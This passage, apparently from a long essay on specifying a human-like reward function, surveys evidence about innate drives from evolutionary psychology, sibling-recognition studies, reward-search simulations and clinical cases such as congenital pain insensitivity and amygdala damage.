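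Byrnes mentions Panksepp's list but recommends starting with something more basic, the stereotyped ways that animals act toward members of their own species. Rodents threaten and bite, groom and snuggle, roll onto their backs in submission, and play. Each of these behaviors probably has some internal signal behind it, and social rewards may use the same signals. He suspects that the signals behind attacking and grooming also help determine whether another individual counts as an enemy or a friend. The method can also expose gaps. Byrnes found no place for submission in his account of compassion and admiration, so he proposed a separate drive to be feared. The method generates hypotheses, which would still have to pass the tests for reward.

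Innate drives are much harder to infer from the behavior of people, because most of what adults do to one another comes from learning and culture. A handshake, a bow and a kiss on the cheek can all express the same friendliness, so the differences between them are not evidence of three separate circuits. Behavior in early childhood is a partial exception, and so is behavior that a person could not have copied from others. Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt filmed children born deaf and blind who smiled, laughed and cried much as other children do.

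Jessica Tracy and David Matsumoto (2008) compared blind and sighted judo competitors at the 2004 Olympic and Paralympic Games. Athletes blind from birth raised their arms and expanded their chests after winning, as sighted athletes did, and slumped their shoulders after losing. Sighted losers from Western, individualistic countries slumped less, perhaps because they had learned to hide their shame. Without the blind athletes, an observer might have concluded that the slump was a custom of certain countries. These postures are good candidates for built-in reactions to winning and losing. We can't infer from them whether the athletes found other people's admiration rewarding, because raising an arm could be a reflex, like a gull chick's peck.

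## From evolutionary pressures to reward functions

Natural selection built whatever innate drives people have, so we should be able to learn something about those drives from the problems our ancestors faced. Evolutionary psychologists start from such a problem and work out what kind of mental mechanism would have solved it. Computer scientists have applied the same idea by searching through reward functions, giving different ones to simulated learners and seeing which learners do best. Both methods can suggest drives that nobody had thought to look for. But natural selection favors whatever works, and several different reward functions may work about equally well.

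### From an adaptive problem to a design

In *From Function to Structure*, Cosmides and Tooby (1995) present their method as a way to answer Marr's question of what a system computes and why. A researcher first defines an adaptive problem, one that recurred over many generations and whose solution tended to help individuals reproduce. The researcher then lists what any solution would have to compute, predicts from this list how the mental program should behave, and tests the predictions on living people.

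Cosmides and Tooby's main example is trading favors. Biologists had shown with game theory that this kind of cooperation cannot evolve unless individuals can detect cheats and exclude them from future dealings. People everywhere trade favors, so Cosmides and Tooby predicted that people would be unusually good at reasoning about cheating. They tested this with a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. People see four cards, each with information on both sides, and decide which ones to turn over to find out whether anyone has broken a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Cosmides and Tooby report that fewer than a quarter of people usually get it right, but roughly two-thirds to four-fifths do when breaking the rule means taking a benefit without giving what is required in return. The improvement also appears with unfamiliar rules, but not with violations other than cheating.

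This is evidence about reasoning rather than reward, since someone could be good at spotting cheats without minding them. But it shows how the method can produce detailed predictions before anyone knows which cells are involved. Cosmides and Tooby concede that many programs can solve the same problem, so a program's function does not fully determine its design, but they think it leaves few enough candidates to test. They also doubt that general facts about neurons could replace this analysis, because much the same nervous tissue runs the different mental programs of millions of species.

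### How people recognize siblings

The best-developed example that involves motivation is kin detection. Helping a relative can spread one's own genes, because relatives share them. William Hamilton worked out when such help pays. *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* gives the rule as

r > c/b

where r is the degree of relatedness, c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the relative. For a full sibling r is 0.5, and for a half-sibling it is 0.25. Suppose that a favor costs the helper 1 unit of reproductive success and brings the sibling 3. Then c/b is about 0.33, so natural selection favors doing it for a full sibling but not for a half-sibling. Relatedness also matters for mating, because the children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene.

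Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, asked what a system for recognizing siblings would have to compute. People cannot observe relatedness directly, so the system needs cues. It cannot learn from scratch which cues are reliable, because checking them would require already knowing who is related. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that the core cues must be part of the evolved design.

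They proposed two cues for recognizing siblings. The first, maternal perinatal association, is seeing your own mother care for a newborn, who is very probably your sibling. Younger siblings can't use this cue because they weren't alive when their older siblings were born, so they should rely on the second, the number of years they lived with the other child while growing up. In the model, the brain combines these cues into a single number for each familiar person, the kinship index. A higher index makes someone more willing to help that person and more averse to sex with them.

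The model predicts that years together should matter a lot to younger siblings, but little or not at all to older siblings who saw the baby arrive. Lieberman and colleagues tested this with questionnaires given to more than 600 people, mostly young adults. In the study of altruism, 154 people reported how many favors they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Others rated how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked how wrong 19 acts were, including sex between a brother and sister.

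When the maternal cue was absent, people who had lived with a sibling longer were more altruistic toward that sibling, more disgusted by the idea of sex with them and more opposed to incest in general. The correlations were of similar size. When the cue was present, years together predicted none of these things. Among older siblings, who could have had both cues, the results were:

| Response | Cue | Correlation | Correlation after controlling for the other cue |
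|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Mother caring for the newborn | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Altruism | Years together | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Moral opposition to incest | Mother caring for the newborn | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Moral opposition to incest | Years together | 0.18 | 0.01 |

If each cue acted directly on altruism and disgust, we would expect their effects to add up. Instead, the maternal cue made the other one irrelevant, and it did so for two very different kinds of response. Lieberman and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the brain combines the cues before using them. Lieberman also told Live Science (2007) that about 14 to 15 years together produce the same feelings as the maternal cue. A rough version of the rule would then be:

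```
if mother was seen caring for this person as a newborn:
    kinship index = 1
else:
    kinship index = years together / 14.5, up to a maximum of 1
```

A boy who has lived with his older sister for seven years would have an index of about 0.5 for her. The straight-line increase is only the simplest guess, but the questionnaires provided evidence about how triggers combine, which is the third of the six levels of detail.

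Some of this evidence is thin. About 84 percent of older siblings had the maternal cue, so the comparison depends on the few who didn't, and the figures for moral opposition come from 30 people. The researchers also didn't ask people whether they had seen their mother care for a baby. They counted the cue as present if a person had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same mother, so the measure is partly a belief about kinship. It still predicted altruism after the researchers controlled for beliefs about kinship. Years of living together also predicted altruism toward siblings whom people believed to be adopted or step-siblings.

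The altruism result has held up well. Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, report six studies, two in California and one each in Hawaii, Belgium, Argentina and Dominica, and the results again supported both cues. In the Dominican study, people in a village of about 600 answered questions that included whether they would serve a sibling's jail sentence. One Californian sample has the same age range and average age as the 2007 altruism sample, so it may include many of the same students, but that leaves five others. Tanskanen, Danielsbacka and Rotkirch (2021), in *Kin detection cues and sibling relationship quality in adulthood*, found the same pattern in contact, emotional closeness and help between adult siblings in a large Finnish sample.

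The evidence on incest is less consistent. Lieberman and colleagues found that people's moral opposition to it depended on how long they had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not with one of the same sex. This makes sense if the system evolved to prevent inbreeding. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found the reverse, though in a small sample.

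### What the sibling studies leave open

Researchers still disagree about which years of living together matter. Much of the older evidence comes from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up in the same group and rarely married each other, and from Taiwanese families that adopted a baby girl as a future wife for their son. Joseph Shepher concluded from the kibbutzim that the first six years are decisive, while Arthur Wolf concluded from the Taiwanese marriages that the first three are. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* points out that Shepher's conclusion depended on 14 marriages and that his reasoning could also support a limit of three years. Lieberman and colleagues found that, without the maternal cue, total years together predicted people's responses better than the age at which they began living together. We can't tell from evolutionary reasoning whether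 to expect a system that learns during a fixed period, as in imprinting, or one that keeps a running total throughout childhood, because either would have identified most siblings.

It also didn't predict how people would use information about fathers. Sznycer and colleagues tested whether seeing one's father care for a newborn increases altruism, since this would help distinguish full siblings from half-siblings. They found no effect. They had already noted that fatherhood is a less reliable cue, because an estimated 2 to 9 percent of men in foraging societies unknowingly raise another man's child. They could have explained either result, so they needed the data to learn which was right.

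A strong evolutionary pressure also doesn't guarantee that a species has a mechanism to deal with it. Wilcox, in *Incest Isn’t Taboo in Nature*, reports on a review of experimental studies that found that avoiding mating with close relatives is the exception among animals. Biologists had long assumed that most animals do so.

The most important gap is between the kinship index and reward. A person who would give a sibling a kidney might find the sibling's happiness rewarding, find their suffering painful, want to keep their company, or take pride in being a good brother. Any of these motives could lead people to help in roughly the way Hamilton's rule favors, and the questionnaires do not distinguish between them. The index would be one quantity in a reward function, and we would still need to know how it affects the reward.

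### The matching problem

Subrena Smith, a philosopher at the University of New Hampshire, argues that evolutionary psychologists cannot establish that such mechanisms even exist. She made the argument in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019) and summarized it in *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn’t Possible* (2020). To explain a present-day behavior by an ancestral mechanism, a researcher has to identify the present-day mechanism that corresponds to the ancestral one, and show that both have the same function and that the present one has this function because it descends from the ancestral one. Smith calls this the matching problem. Minds don't fossilize, so we know very little about the ancestral mechanisms. Similar mechanisms in ancestors and modern people could also result from similar experiences rather than from inheritance.

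Evolutionary psychologists often reply that we can infer ancestral mechanisms from the problems our ancestors faced. Since predators were a danger, for example, there must have been a mechanism for avoiding them. Smith answers that not every mental structure is an adaptation, and that there is no single correct way to divide the problems. "Avoiding predators" could be one problem or a collection of smaller ones, such as noticing snakes, keeping away from tall grass and staying near other people. Each of these could be divided further. This matters when writing a reward function, because one drive to avoid predators would make a quite different program from five narrower drives.

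ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible?* accepts most of Smith's premises but rejects the conclusion. It gives a good example of how inferring that a trait is an adaptation can go wrong. If everyone could read and nobody remembered a time when people couldn't, reading would look like an adaptation because it is complex, useful and universal. But the reply points out that Smith accepts the eye-blink reflex as an adaptation, partly because all mammals have it. Comparisons with other species can provide the same kind of evidence for mental traits. Sibling recognition is a fair candidate because many mammals treat individuals they grew up with as kin. For example, ground squirrels raised together are less aggressive toward each other as adults, even if unrelated.

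The reply admits that traits found only in humans are harder. For these, it recommends judging an evolutionary hypothesis like any other scientific hypothesis, by whether it explains the evidence better than its rivals. Why Evolution Is True's *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020) also considers Smith's standard too strict.

Another group of critics, Moore, Witherington and colleagues (2022), argues in *How Deep Do We Have to Go to Rehabilitate Evolutionary Psychology?* that treating the mind as a set of evolved programs is incompatible with taking development seriously. Their complaint resembles Lehrman's objection to the word "innate", so the ducklings that need to hear peeping are a problem for evolutionary psychologists too.

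Smith's argument is only a limited problem for specifying a drive, because a designer wants to know what people find rewarding now. If people today have a built-in rule that makes siblings matter to them, it works the same way whether or not an ancestor had it for the same reason. The matching problem does weaken any claim that a drive must exist because it would have been useful. The sibling studies mostly avoid this problem because their evidence comes from living people. Researchers used evolutionary theory to decide which cues to look for, but those cues would predict altruism just as well if the theory about their origin were wrong.

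### What the genome can reach

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, raised a different objection, based on the symbol grounding problem, in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Turner compares the genome to a programmer who wants an AI to value trees but has to write the code before training, when nobody knows which parts of the network will represent a tree. Turner infers that the genome cannot specify a circuit that detects when you are thinking about your family, about cheating on a partner or about someone of higher status. It can specify one that responds to a cute face, because it can wire that circuit to signals from the eye.

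One possible answer is that people's brains are organized similarly, so the genome could predict roughly where the concept of a person will be. Turner replies that people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual location would miss the concept in them, and they would lack any values that depended on it. Since blind people do care about others, Turner thinks no such circuit explains why people in general care about others. Turner first put the chance that the genome has found some way to detect such thoughts at under 4 percent, raised it to about 8 percent after talking to another researcher, and then lowered it to 3 percent, partly because of Lehrman's arguments.

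*The heritability of human values* criticizes this view using evidence from behavior genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences between people. But Turner's claim is compatible with heritable values, because genes could make one person more compassionate than another without detecting compassionate thoughts. For example, they could make a simple reward stronger or change how fast some part of the brain learns.

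Two other replies suggest how the genome could influence learned concepts indirectly. A commenter on Turner's post points out that animals regulated hunger, danger and mating long before they had brains that could learn complex models of the world. The genome could connect the newer learning system to signals from these older systems, which the brain receives as bodily feelings. Turner agrees that this may have made such influence easier to evolve, but doubts that it helps much with something like love for one's family.

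Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and neuroscience, proposes "correlation-guided proxy matching", in which a crude innate circuit responds to roughly the right things early in life. It becomes connected to a learned circuit that tends to be active at the same time, and the learned circuit can then take over. Imprinting is one example. Byrnes's short-term predictors play much the same role, and he thinks Cannell's idea is very much on the right track.

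If Turner is right, Lieberman and colleagues' model needs an extra step, because the eye doesn't send a signal that means "my mother is caring for a newborn." A child might learn to recognize its mother through something like imprinting, and might also have an innate response to a baby's cry or smell. If the brain detected the mother and baby together often enough, it could treat the baby as a sibling. Nobody has shown that children do this, but such a rule would use signals that a fixed circuit could receive. It would also make errors that the original rule wouldn't. For example, a child whose mother looked after a neighbor's newborn every day might come to treat that baby as a sibling.

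### Purposes are tidier than triggers

Byrnes shares Turner's doubts about complicated innate detectors but still thinks evolutionary psychology is useful. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, he distinguishes learning about the mind by thinking about evolution from evolved modularity, the more specific theory that the mind is largely a collection of specialized innate systems for language, physics, social relations and so on. Cosmides and Tooby (2013) compare these systems to expert systems, computer programs that apply specialist rules to one subject. Byrnes thinks evolved modularity is a good starting point for understanding the hypothalamus and brainstem but a bad one for the cortex, which he regards as a general learning system.

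This changes what we should expect an evolved drive to look like. Several studies have found that people like landscapes with water, trees and open grassland, and some researchers think this is because such places were good habitats for our ancestors. Cannell suspects that people just like views that offer a lot of information. Byrnes thinks the evolutionary explanation is probably correct, because an animal in the wrong place may die before it can learn from its mistake, so a built-in preference would be valuable. But he doubts that people have an innate liking for water or trees as such, because the human genome has only about 25,000 genes and the part of the brainstem that he thinks is responsible processes images at low resolution. He proposes that people enjoy any scene that scores highly on some simple visual function, which he cannot specify. Good habitats happen to score highly on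 it, and he expects that some abstract paintings do too.

Known and suspected detectors are similarly crude. The bird detector in a mouse's brainstem responds to a dark shape expanding in the upper part of the mouse's view. The spider detector that Byrnes proposed in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* would respond to skittering movement, so even "detecting spiders" only approximately describes its purpose. We could not have worked out from either detector's purpose alone which harmless things would set it off, and a reward function has to include them.

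The same problem is worse for social goals. High status would have helped our ancestors survive and have children, so an argument from function might lead us to expect an innate drive for it. Byrnes considers status too abstract to be an innate goal and thinks people seek it because of a more basic reward for approval. Cannell thinks children learn to seek it because they have a general drive for empowerment, which roughly means controlling their surroundings and having many options in the future, and they soon discover how much depends on what their parents think. Byrnes replies that an infant couldn't calculate which actions would lead to empowerment. In his view, calling the desire for status an approximation to empowerment explains almost nothing about what the desire is or how the brain produces it.

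In all three explanations, people seek status, and this would have helped our ancestors in similar ways. Evolutionary function therefore helps explain why people came to want status, but it can't be used to identify which reward makes them want it. Byrnes and Cannell disagree about this, even though they agree that a full description of the human reward function would probably take thousands of lines of pseudocode.

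### Choosing the reward whose learner does best

A simulation can test whether a proposed reward would in fact have helped a learner succeed. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a precise problem. It has four ingredients: a learning agent A, a set of possible reward functions, a range of environments, and a measure of fitness F. The agent spends a lifetime in an environment E, learning from reward function r, and this produces a history h of everything that happened. The optimal reward function r\* is the one that gives the highest average fitness:

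r\* = the r that maximizes the average of F(h) over all environments

Unlike reward, fitness is a score for the whole life, and the agent never sees it.

Singh and colleagues tested whether fitness itself is the best reward, using a simulated grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The positions of the food and water varied between lifetimes but not within them. Eating made the agent full for one step and added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Each agent lived for 75,000 steps.

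The best one was:

| Agent's state | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Full and thirsty | 1.0 |
| Full, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty of this kind, even though thirst does not reduce fitness. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. When avoiding thirst was too rewarding, the agents drank so much that they rarely ate.

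An agent rewarded only for eating could eventually learn to value water, just as a child learns to value coins. But it would have to connect a drink in one corner with a meal some distance away, and it would miss meals while it learned. A built-in penalty for thirst makes water valuable at once, though the agent still has to learn where the water is, because that differs between lifetimes. Singh and colleagues suggest that, in general, the innate rewards shaped by evolution capture what stays the same across environments, while learned values capture what is particular to one of them.

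Their second experiment produced something like curiosity. The agent lived with two boxes and could eat only by opening a closed box and eating immediately, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made hunger slightly less unpleasant while a box was half open. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes during the first half of their lives, when it did them no good, and could feed themselves as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward began to learn only then. Anyone watching only the first 10,000 steps would have seen what looked like pointless play and could not have guessed its function.

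### Rewards that suit the learner

The best reward function depends on what the learner is bad at. Suppose an animal can reach either a berry one step away or a nut three steps away, but not both. The berry is worth 1 unit of fitness and the nut 3. An impatient animal with a discount factor of 0.5 values the berry at 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the nut at 3 × 0.5³ = 0.375, so if its rewards equal fitness, it takes the berry. If its reward for the nut were 5 instead, it would value the nut at 0.625 and choose it, gaining more fitness. A patient animal with a discount factor of 0.9 doesn't need this exaggeration, because it already values the berry at 0.9 and the nut at about 2.2. In 2010, Singh, Lewis and Jonathan Sorg showed in simulations that well-chosen rewards can make up for several such limits, including being unable to plan far ahead.

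Animals also have limited time to learn. Under the right conditions, the learning method that Singh and colleagues used eventually finds the best behavior for any reward function, but animals don't live long enough to rely on this. A shaping bonus that later penalties exactly cancel doesn't change an animal's final habits, but it can help the animal acquire them sooner. Natural selection could therefore favor a built-in reaction that would be invisible in a well-practiced adult.

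Even adding the same constant to every reward can change an agent's behavior. In the food and water experiment, agents began by expecting a reward of about zero from every action. Being hungry always brought a small negative reward, so each action they tried turned out slightly worse than expected and the untried ones looked better, which encouraged them to explore. Singh and colleagues suggest that the simplest fitness-based rewards, which were positive for eating and zero for everything else, did very poorly because they lacked this effect.

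Rachit Dubey, Thomas Griffiths and Peter Dayan used the same approach in 2022 to ask why people get used to good things and compare what they have with what they might have had. They gave simulated learners a reward with three parts:

reward = w₁ × outcome + w₂ × (outcome − expected outcome) + w₃ × (outcome − aspiration)

The weights w determine how much each part counts. Suppose that all three weights are 1, a meal is worth 10, and the agent expected 8 and aspires to 12. The reward is 10 + 2 − 2 = 10. Once the agent expects such meals, the same meal gives 10 + 0 − 2 = 8. Across a wide range of simulated environments, agents that made such comparisons learned faster and collected more than agents rewarded only for the outcome. Falling short of an aspiration pushed them to explore, and taking expectations into account helped most when rewards were rare or the environment changed. These agents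 were also less happy, in the sense that they received less of this reward on average. Agents that aspired to too much performed badly because they kept abandoning good options.

This is a plausible explanation for a familiar kind of dissatisfaction, but Dubey and colleagues chose the three parts because psychologists had already described habituation and comparison in people. The simulations show that such a reward would have been useful, not that people have it. People might also become dissatisfied because they learn that looking for something better often succeeds.

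### Evolving concern for others

Rewards that benefit someone else are harder to evolve, because they put the individual who has them at a disadvantage. Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind studied this in 2018 with two simulated games for five players. In one, apples grew only if somebody spent time cleaning a polluted river, and cleaning brought no reward. In the other, apples grew back faster when there were other apples nearby, so greedy players could strip the orchard bare. The players came from a population of 50 agents that learned by reinforcement learning. Each agent's reward combined the apples it collected with the output of a small neural network, which took into account how the other players were doing. Simulated evolution adjusted this network.

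Whether cooperation evolved depended on how selection worked. When each agent had its own reward network and met the others at random, selfish agents benefited from the work of cooperative ones, and concern for others did not spread. Cooperation did evolve when agents were grouped with others that had been similarly cooperative. It also evolved when all the players in a game shared a reward network and selection favored networks that did well for the whole group. In that version, the part of each agent that chose its actions still evolved according to that agent's own success.

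The results support the idea that natural selection can produce a reward for other people's success. They also show why such a reward is hard to infer from evolutionary reasoning alone. We would need to know how our ancestors' groups formed, how often people moved between them and how well they could avoid selfish partners. Anthropologists have some evidence on each question, but much less than a simulation requires.

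### One answer or many

Searches for the best reward function tend to determine only some of its features. In the food and water experiment, the penalty for thirst had to be close to a particular value. But the best reward function also gave a full agent twice as much reward if it was thirsty, which makes no obvious sense. An agent had to quench its thirst before it could eat, and thirst usually took several steps to return, so it was rarely full and thirsty at once. The doubled reward therefore probably had little effect on fitness. If we found a similar oddity in an animal, it would be a mistake to look for its purpose.

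Evolution may also produce different reward functions from the same starting conditions. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated agents hunted for food in a two-dimensional world. Each agent inherited a reward function from its parent, with small random changes, and learned from it throughout its life. An agent's age and energy determined when it reproduced and died, which is closer to natural selection than having researchers pick the best agents. Rewards for food reliably became positive. Some rewards for movement became slightly negative, as expected, since moving uses energy. Others became strongly positive, which made the agents restless and wasteful, yet their populations survived. Someone who knew everything about this world and reasoned carefully from function would probably have predicted only the slightly negative rewards for movement.

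Real evolution ran for far longer than any simulation and may have eliminated more of the wasteful solutions. It could also draw on a far wider range of reward functions. A simulation can find only the rewards its researchers allow for, and Wang and colleagues gave their reward network direct information about how well the other players were doing, whereas no brain receives another person's reward as a number. A more informative search would be limited to signals that a fixed circuit could receive, such as a baby's cry or three dark blobs, and would leave the learner to connect them with other people.

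## Evidence from psychiatric and genetic conditions

A few people are born unable to feel pain, some never feel full after a meal, and certain brain diseases leave a person almost without fear. If someone lacks one drive but has the others and ordinary intelligence, the missing drive probably depends on a component of its own. Such cases can help show how the human reward function divides into parts, which is hard to see in people whose drives all work.

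### Single and double dissociations

In a single dissociation, a condition impairs one ability and spares another. Suppose a patient no longer fears snakes but still gets angry at insults. Fear and anger may depend on separate parts, or they may share a part that fear depends on more. If fear fails when the shared part falls below 80 percent of its normal strength, and anger fails only below 40 percent, damage that leaves 60 percent will remove fear alone. Suppose another patient still fears snakes but never gets angry. Together the two patients form a double dissociation, which the shared part cannot explain, because any damage to it that removed anger would also remove fear.

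Even a double dissociation doesn't show that two drives are wholly separate. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, considers two mechanisms that overlap almost completely. If fear and anger shared 99 components and had one each of their own, damage to fear's own component in one patient and anger's in another could still produce a double dissociation. Simulated neural networks with no obvious modules can also produce double dissociations, although Bullinaria and Chater (2010), in *Double dissociation, modularity, and distributed organization*, reply that these tend to disappear as the networks get larger.

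The inference can also fail when a patient compensates for a missing drive by reaching the same behavior through a different route, so that the drive looks intact. A condition may have diffuse effects on learning, hormones or attention that make an intact drive look impaired. Both problems are worse when the condition is present from birth. *Commentary on Thomas* notes that learning reshapes the undamaged parts of a brain as well as the damaged ones. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop has argued for studying groups of children to see how their impairments develop together, and a Lancaster University reference entry adds that striking dissociations are rare in children and change with age.

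### Inborn insensitivity to pain

A ten-year-old boy in northern Pakistan who felt no pain put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as street theater. He died just before his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof. Cox, Reimann and colleagues later studied six children from three families in the region who had never felt pain anywhere in their bodies (*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, 2006). The children could feel touch, warmth, cold, pressure and tickling, and their parents, teachers and doctors considered them normally intelligent. All of them had injured their lips or tongues by biting them when they were small.

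Each family had a different mutation in the same gene, SCN9A, which encodes a channel that pain-sensing nerve cells use to fire. When Cox and colleagues put the mutated genes into cultured cells, the channels carried no current above the background level. Losing this channel is about as close as human genetics comes to removing a single drive, but people with SCN9A mutations commonly lack a sense of smell as well (Mckenzie, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification*). Mutations in other genes cause painlessness in different ways, and some prevent the pain-sensing cells from developing at all.

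In these children, the mutation probably removes the drive's input and not the rule that makes pain bad. Cox and colleagues think the fault is most likely in the nerves outside the brain, though they can't exclude one inside it. Neurologists have described the reverse condition, pain asymbolia, in which people with brain damage recognize that something hurts but don't mind. So the trigger (level 2 of the six-level scheme) can work without the reward (level 3). Finding where the badness arises has been harder. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient who still found pain unpleasant after losing much of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala, regions that many researchers had linked to the unpleasantness of pain.

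Among the children in Pakistan who could not feel pain, the older ones had learned which events hurt other people, and they acted as if in pain after football tackles. An observer would have inferred from this behavior a drive that the children didn't have.

People who have never felt pain can also help test the theory that we care about other people's pain only because we relive our own. If the theory is right, they should be indifferent to other people's pain. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) reports that they judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people. When they watched videos of injuries with no visible or audible reaction, they rated the pain much lower than the comparison group did and found the videos less upsetting. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings, but this was not true of the comparison group. According to the British Psychological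 Society, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues suggested in a brain-imaging study three years later that the patients made up for their lack of experience by taking the other person's perspective. Personal experience of pain therefore seems to help people recognize a painful event, but they don't need it to respond to a face or a cry. Faces and cries are also the signals that a fixed circuit could most easily detect.

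### Hunger that eating does not end

Prader-Willi syndrome affects around 1 in 20,000 newborns, who lack working copies of certain genes on chromosome 15 that a child normally inherits from the father. *Hyperphagia in Prader–Willi syndrome* (Tauber, Diene and colleagues, 2026) describes how appetite changes with age. Babies with the syndrome feed poorly and fail to gain weight. Toddlers eat normally, but typically between about four and eight years old, children become much more interested in food. Many later develop a constant drive to look for it and rarely feel full. People with the syndrome have a smaller hypothalamus than usual, and those with the smallest tend to overeat most severely.

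A family that locks the kitchen may see very little food-seeking. A participant at the expert meeting behind the review said that "controlled hyperphagia is still hyperphagia." *The Role of the Arcuate Nucleus in Regulating Hunger and Satiety* lists learning disabilities, anxiety, temper outbursts and a shortage of growth hormone among the syndrome's other effects. This chromosome region is strongly linked to hunger, but it also affects much else.

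Knowing the region also doesn't tell us how the rule has changed. Suppose the reward for a bite of food is its tastiness multiplied by hunger, and a meal normally lowers hunger from 10 to 0. If the brain never registers fullness, hunger stays at 10 and the food remains as rewarding as before the meal. If the brain instead doubles the reward for food but still registers fullness, the food is twice as rewarding before the meal and not rewarding at all after it. People with Prader-Willi syndrome clearly have trouble feeling full. Their brain scans also show strong responses to food in areas associated with reward, but Tauber and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is part of the disorder or just how any very hungry brain responds.

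Researchers have made more progress on a much rarer condition, in which people are born without leptin, a hormone from fat cells that signals to the brain how much fat the body has stored. In 2007 Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues showed pictures of food to two adolescents with this condition. At first, activity in the nucleus accumbens rose with how much they liked each food, even when they had just eaten. After a week of leptin injections, activity rose with liking only when they had been fasting. The study had only two patients, but they were tested in both states, as the salt-deprived rats were, and the change suggests that a bodily signal can alter how rewarding food is without any new learning about the food.

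### Fear without an amygdala

A rare genetic disorder called Urbach-Wiethe disease can destroy the amygdala on both sides of the brain. The best-known patient, a woman researchers call S.M., has intelligence in the normal range. For *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues took her to a pet shop. She had told them for years that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them, but she held one for more than three minutes, asked 15 times to touch a larger and more dangerous one, and never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. At a haunted house she walked ahead of the group, rated her fear at 0 throughout and startled one of the monsters by poking it in the head. Films meant to cause disgust, anger, sadness or happiness did so, but those meant to frighten her only entertained her.

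Feinstein and colleagues suspected that a threat from inside the body would be different because it could reach the brainstem without the amygdala. In 2013 a group that included Feinstein gave S.M. and two other women with the same kind of damage a breath of air containing 35 percent carbon dioxide. *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation* notes that this is an established way to provoke anxiety, although healthy people rarely have a full panic attack. *Chronic immobilization stress occludes in vivo cortical activation in an animal model* describes one hypothesis, that the gas sets off an evolved suffocation alarm. All three women panicked, compared with 3 of 12 healthy volunteers. According to the British Psychological Society, the women, unlike the volunteers, showed no nervousness beforehand.

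So "fear" covers at least two systems with different triggers, and a catalogue with one entry for FEAR is too coarse. But this is only a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require someone who fears snakes normally but has lost the suffocation alarm.

The result partly fits Byrnes's division between a brainstem whose functions are built in and an amygdala that learns. But he places his proposed spider detector in the brainstem, and S.M. tried to touch a tarantula even though her brainstem is intact. Perhaps the detector's signal has to pass through the amygdala, or perhaps adults learn most of their fear of spiders.

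The other two women, B.G. and A.M., are identical twins who show how much people with nearly the same damage can differ. A.M.'s startle reflex grows stronger after an unpleasant picture, as most people's does, but B.G.'s does not, according to How Emotions Are Made's *Monozygotic twins with amygdala damage (AM and BG)*. *Amygdala lesion profoundly alters altruistic punishment* reports that one twin responds appropriately to fear signals and has a normal-sized circle of friends, while the other does not. Compensation probably explains this, since the twins share their genes and their disease. In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) injected both twins with a drug similar to adrenaline. B.G. had a panic attack, while A.M. became anxious but did not panic and reported no breathlessness. That difference may mean little, because only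 4 of 15 healthy women panicked on the same dose.

Different parts of the amygdala also have different functions. NEJM Clinician describes a study of five women with Urbach-Wiethe disease whose damage was limited to one subdivision, the basolateral amygdala. They were more alert to frightened faces than other women were.

S.M.'s emotion ratings in everyday life may offer a clue about social drives. For three months, a handheld computer prompted her at random moments to rate 50 emotion words. She consistently gave the lowest rating to only six: afraid, nervous, scared, fearful, guilty and ashamed. Perhaps worrying about other people's disapproval depends partly on the same system as fear of a snake. However, the researchers collected no such ratings from healthy people, who may also rarely feel guilty.

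### Williams syndrome and sociability

Children with Williams syndrome often walk up to strangers and greet them like friends. The syndrome occurs in between 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 20,000 newborns. In 95 percent of cases, the person lacks one copy of the same stretch of 24 genes on chromosome 7, according to *WBSCR Locus*. Intellectual disability, trouble with spatial tasks and sensitivity to sound are also common.

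People with Williams syndrome might approach strangers because they find company unusually rewarding, because they don't find strangers frightening, or because they have trouble holding back. In 2005 Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues scanned 13 people with the syndrome who had normal intelligence. Their amygdalas responded less than other people's to threatening faces but more to threatening scenes, such as a fire. This matches everyday behavior, since people with Williams syndrome tend to have little social anxiety but a lot of other anxiety. The evidence favors the explanation that they don't find strangers frightening, and it further suggests that fear has several parts, but it doesn't rule out that they also find company unusually rewarding.

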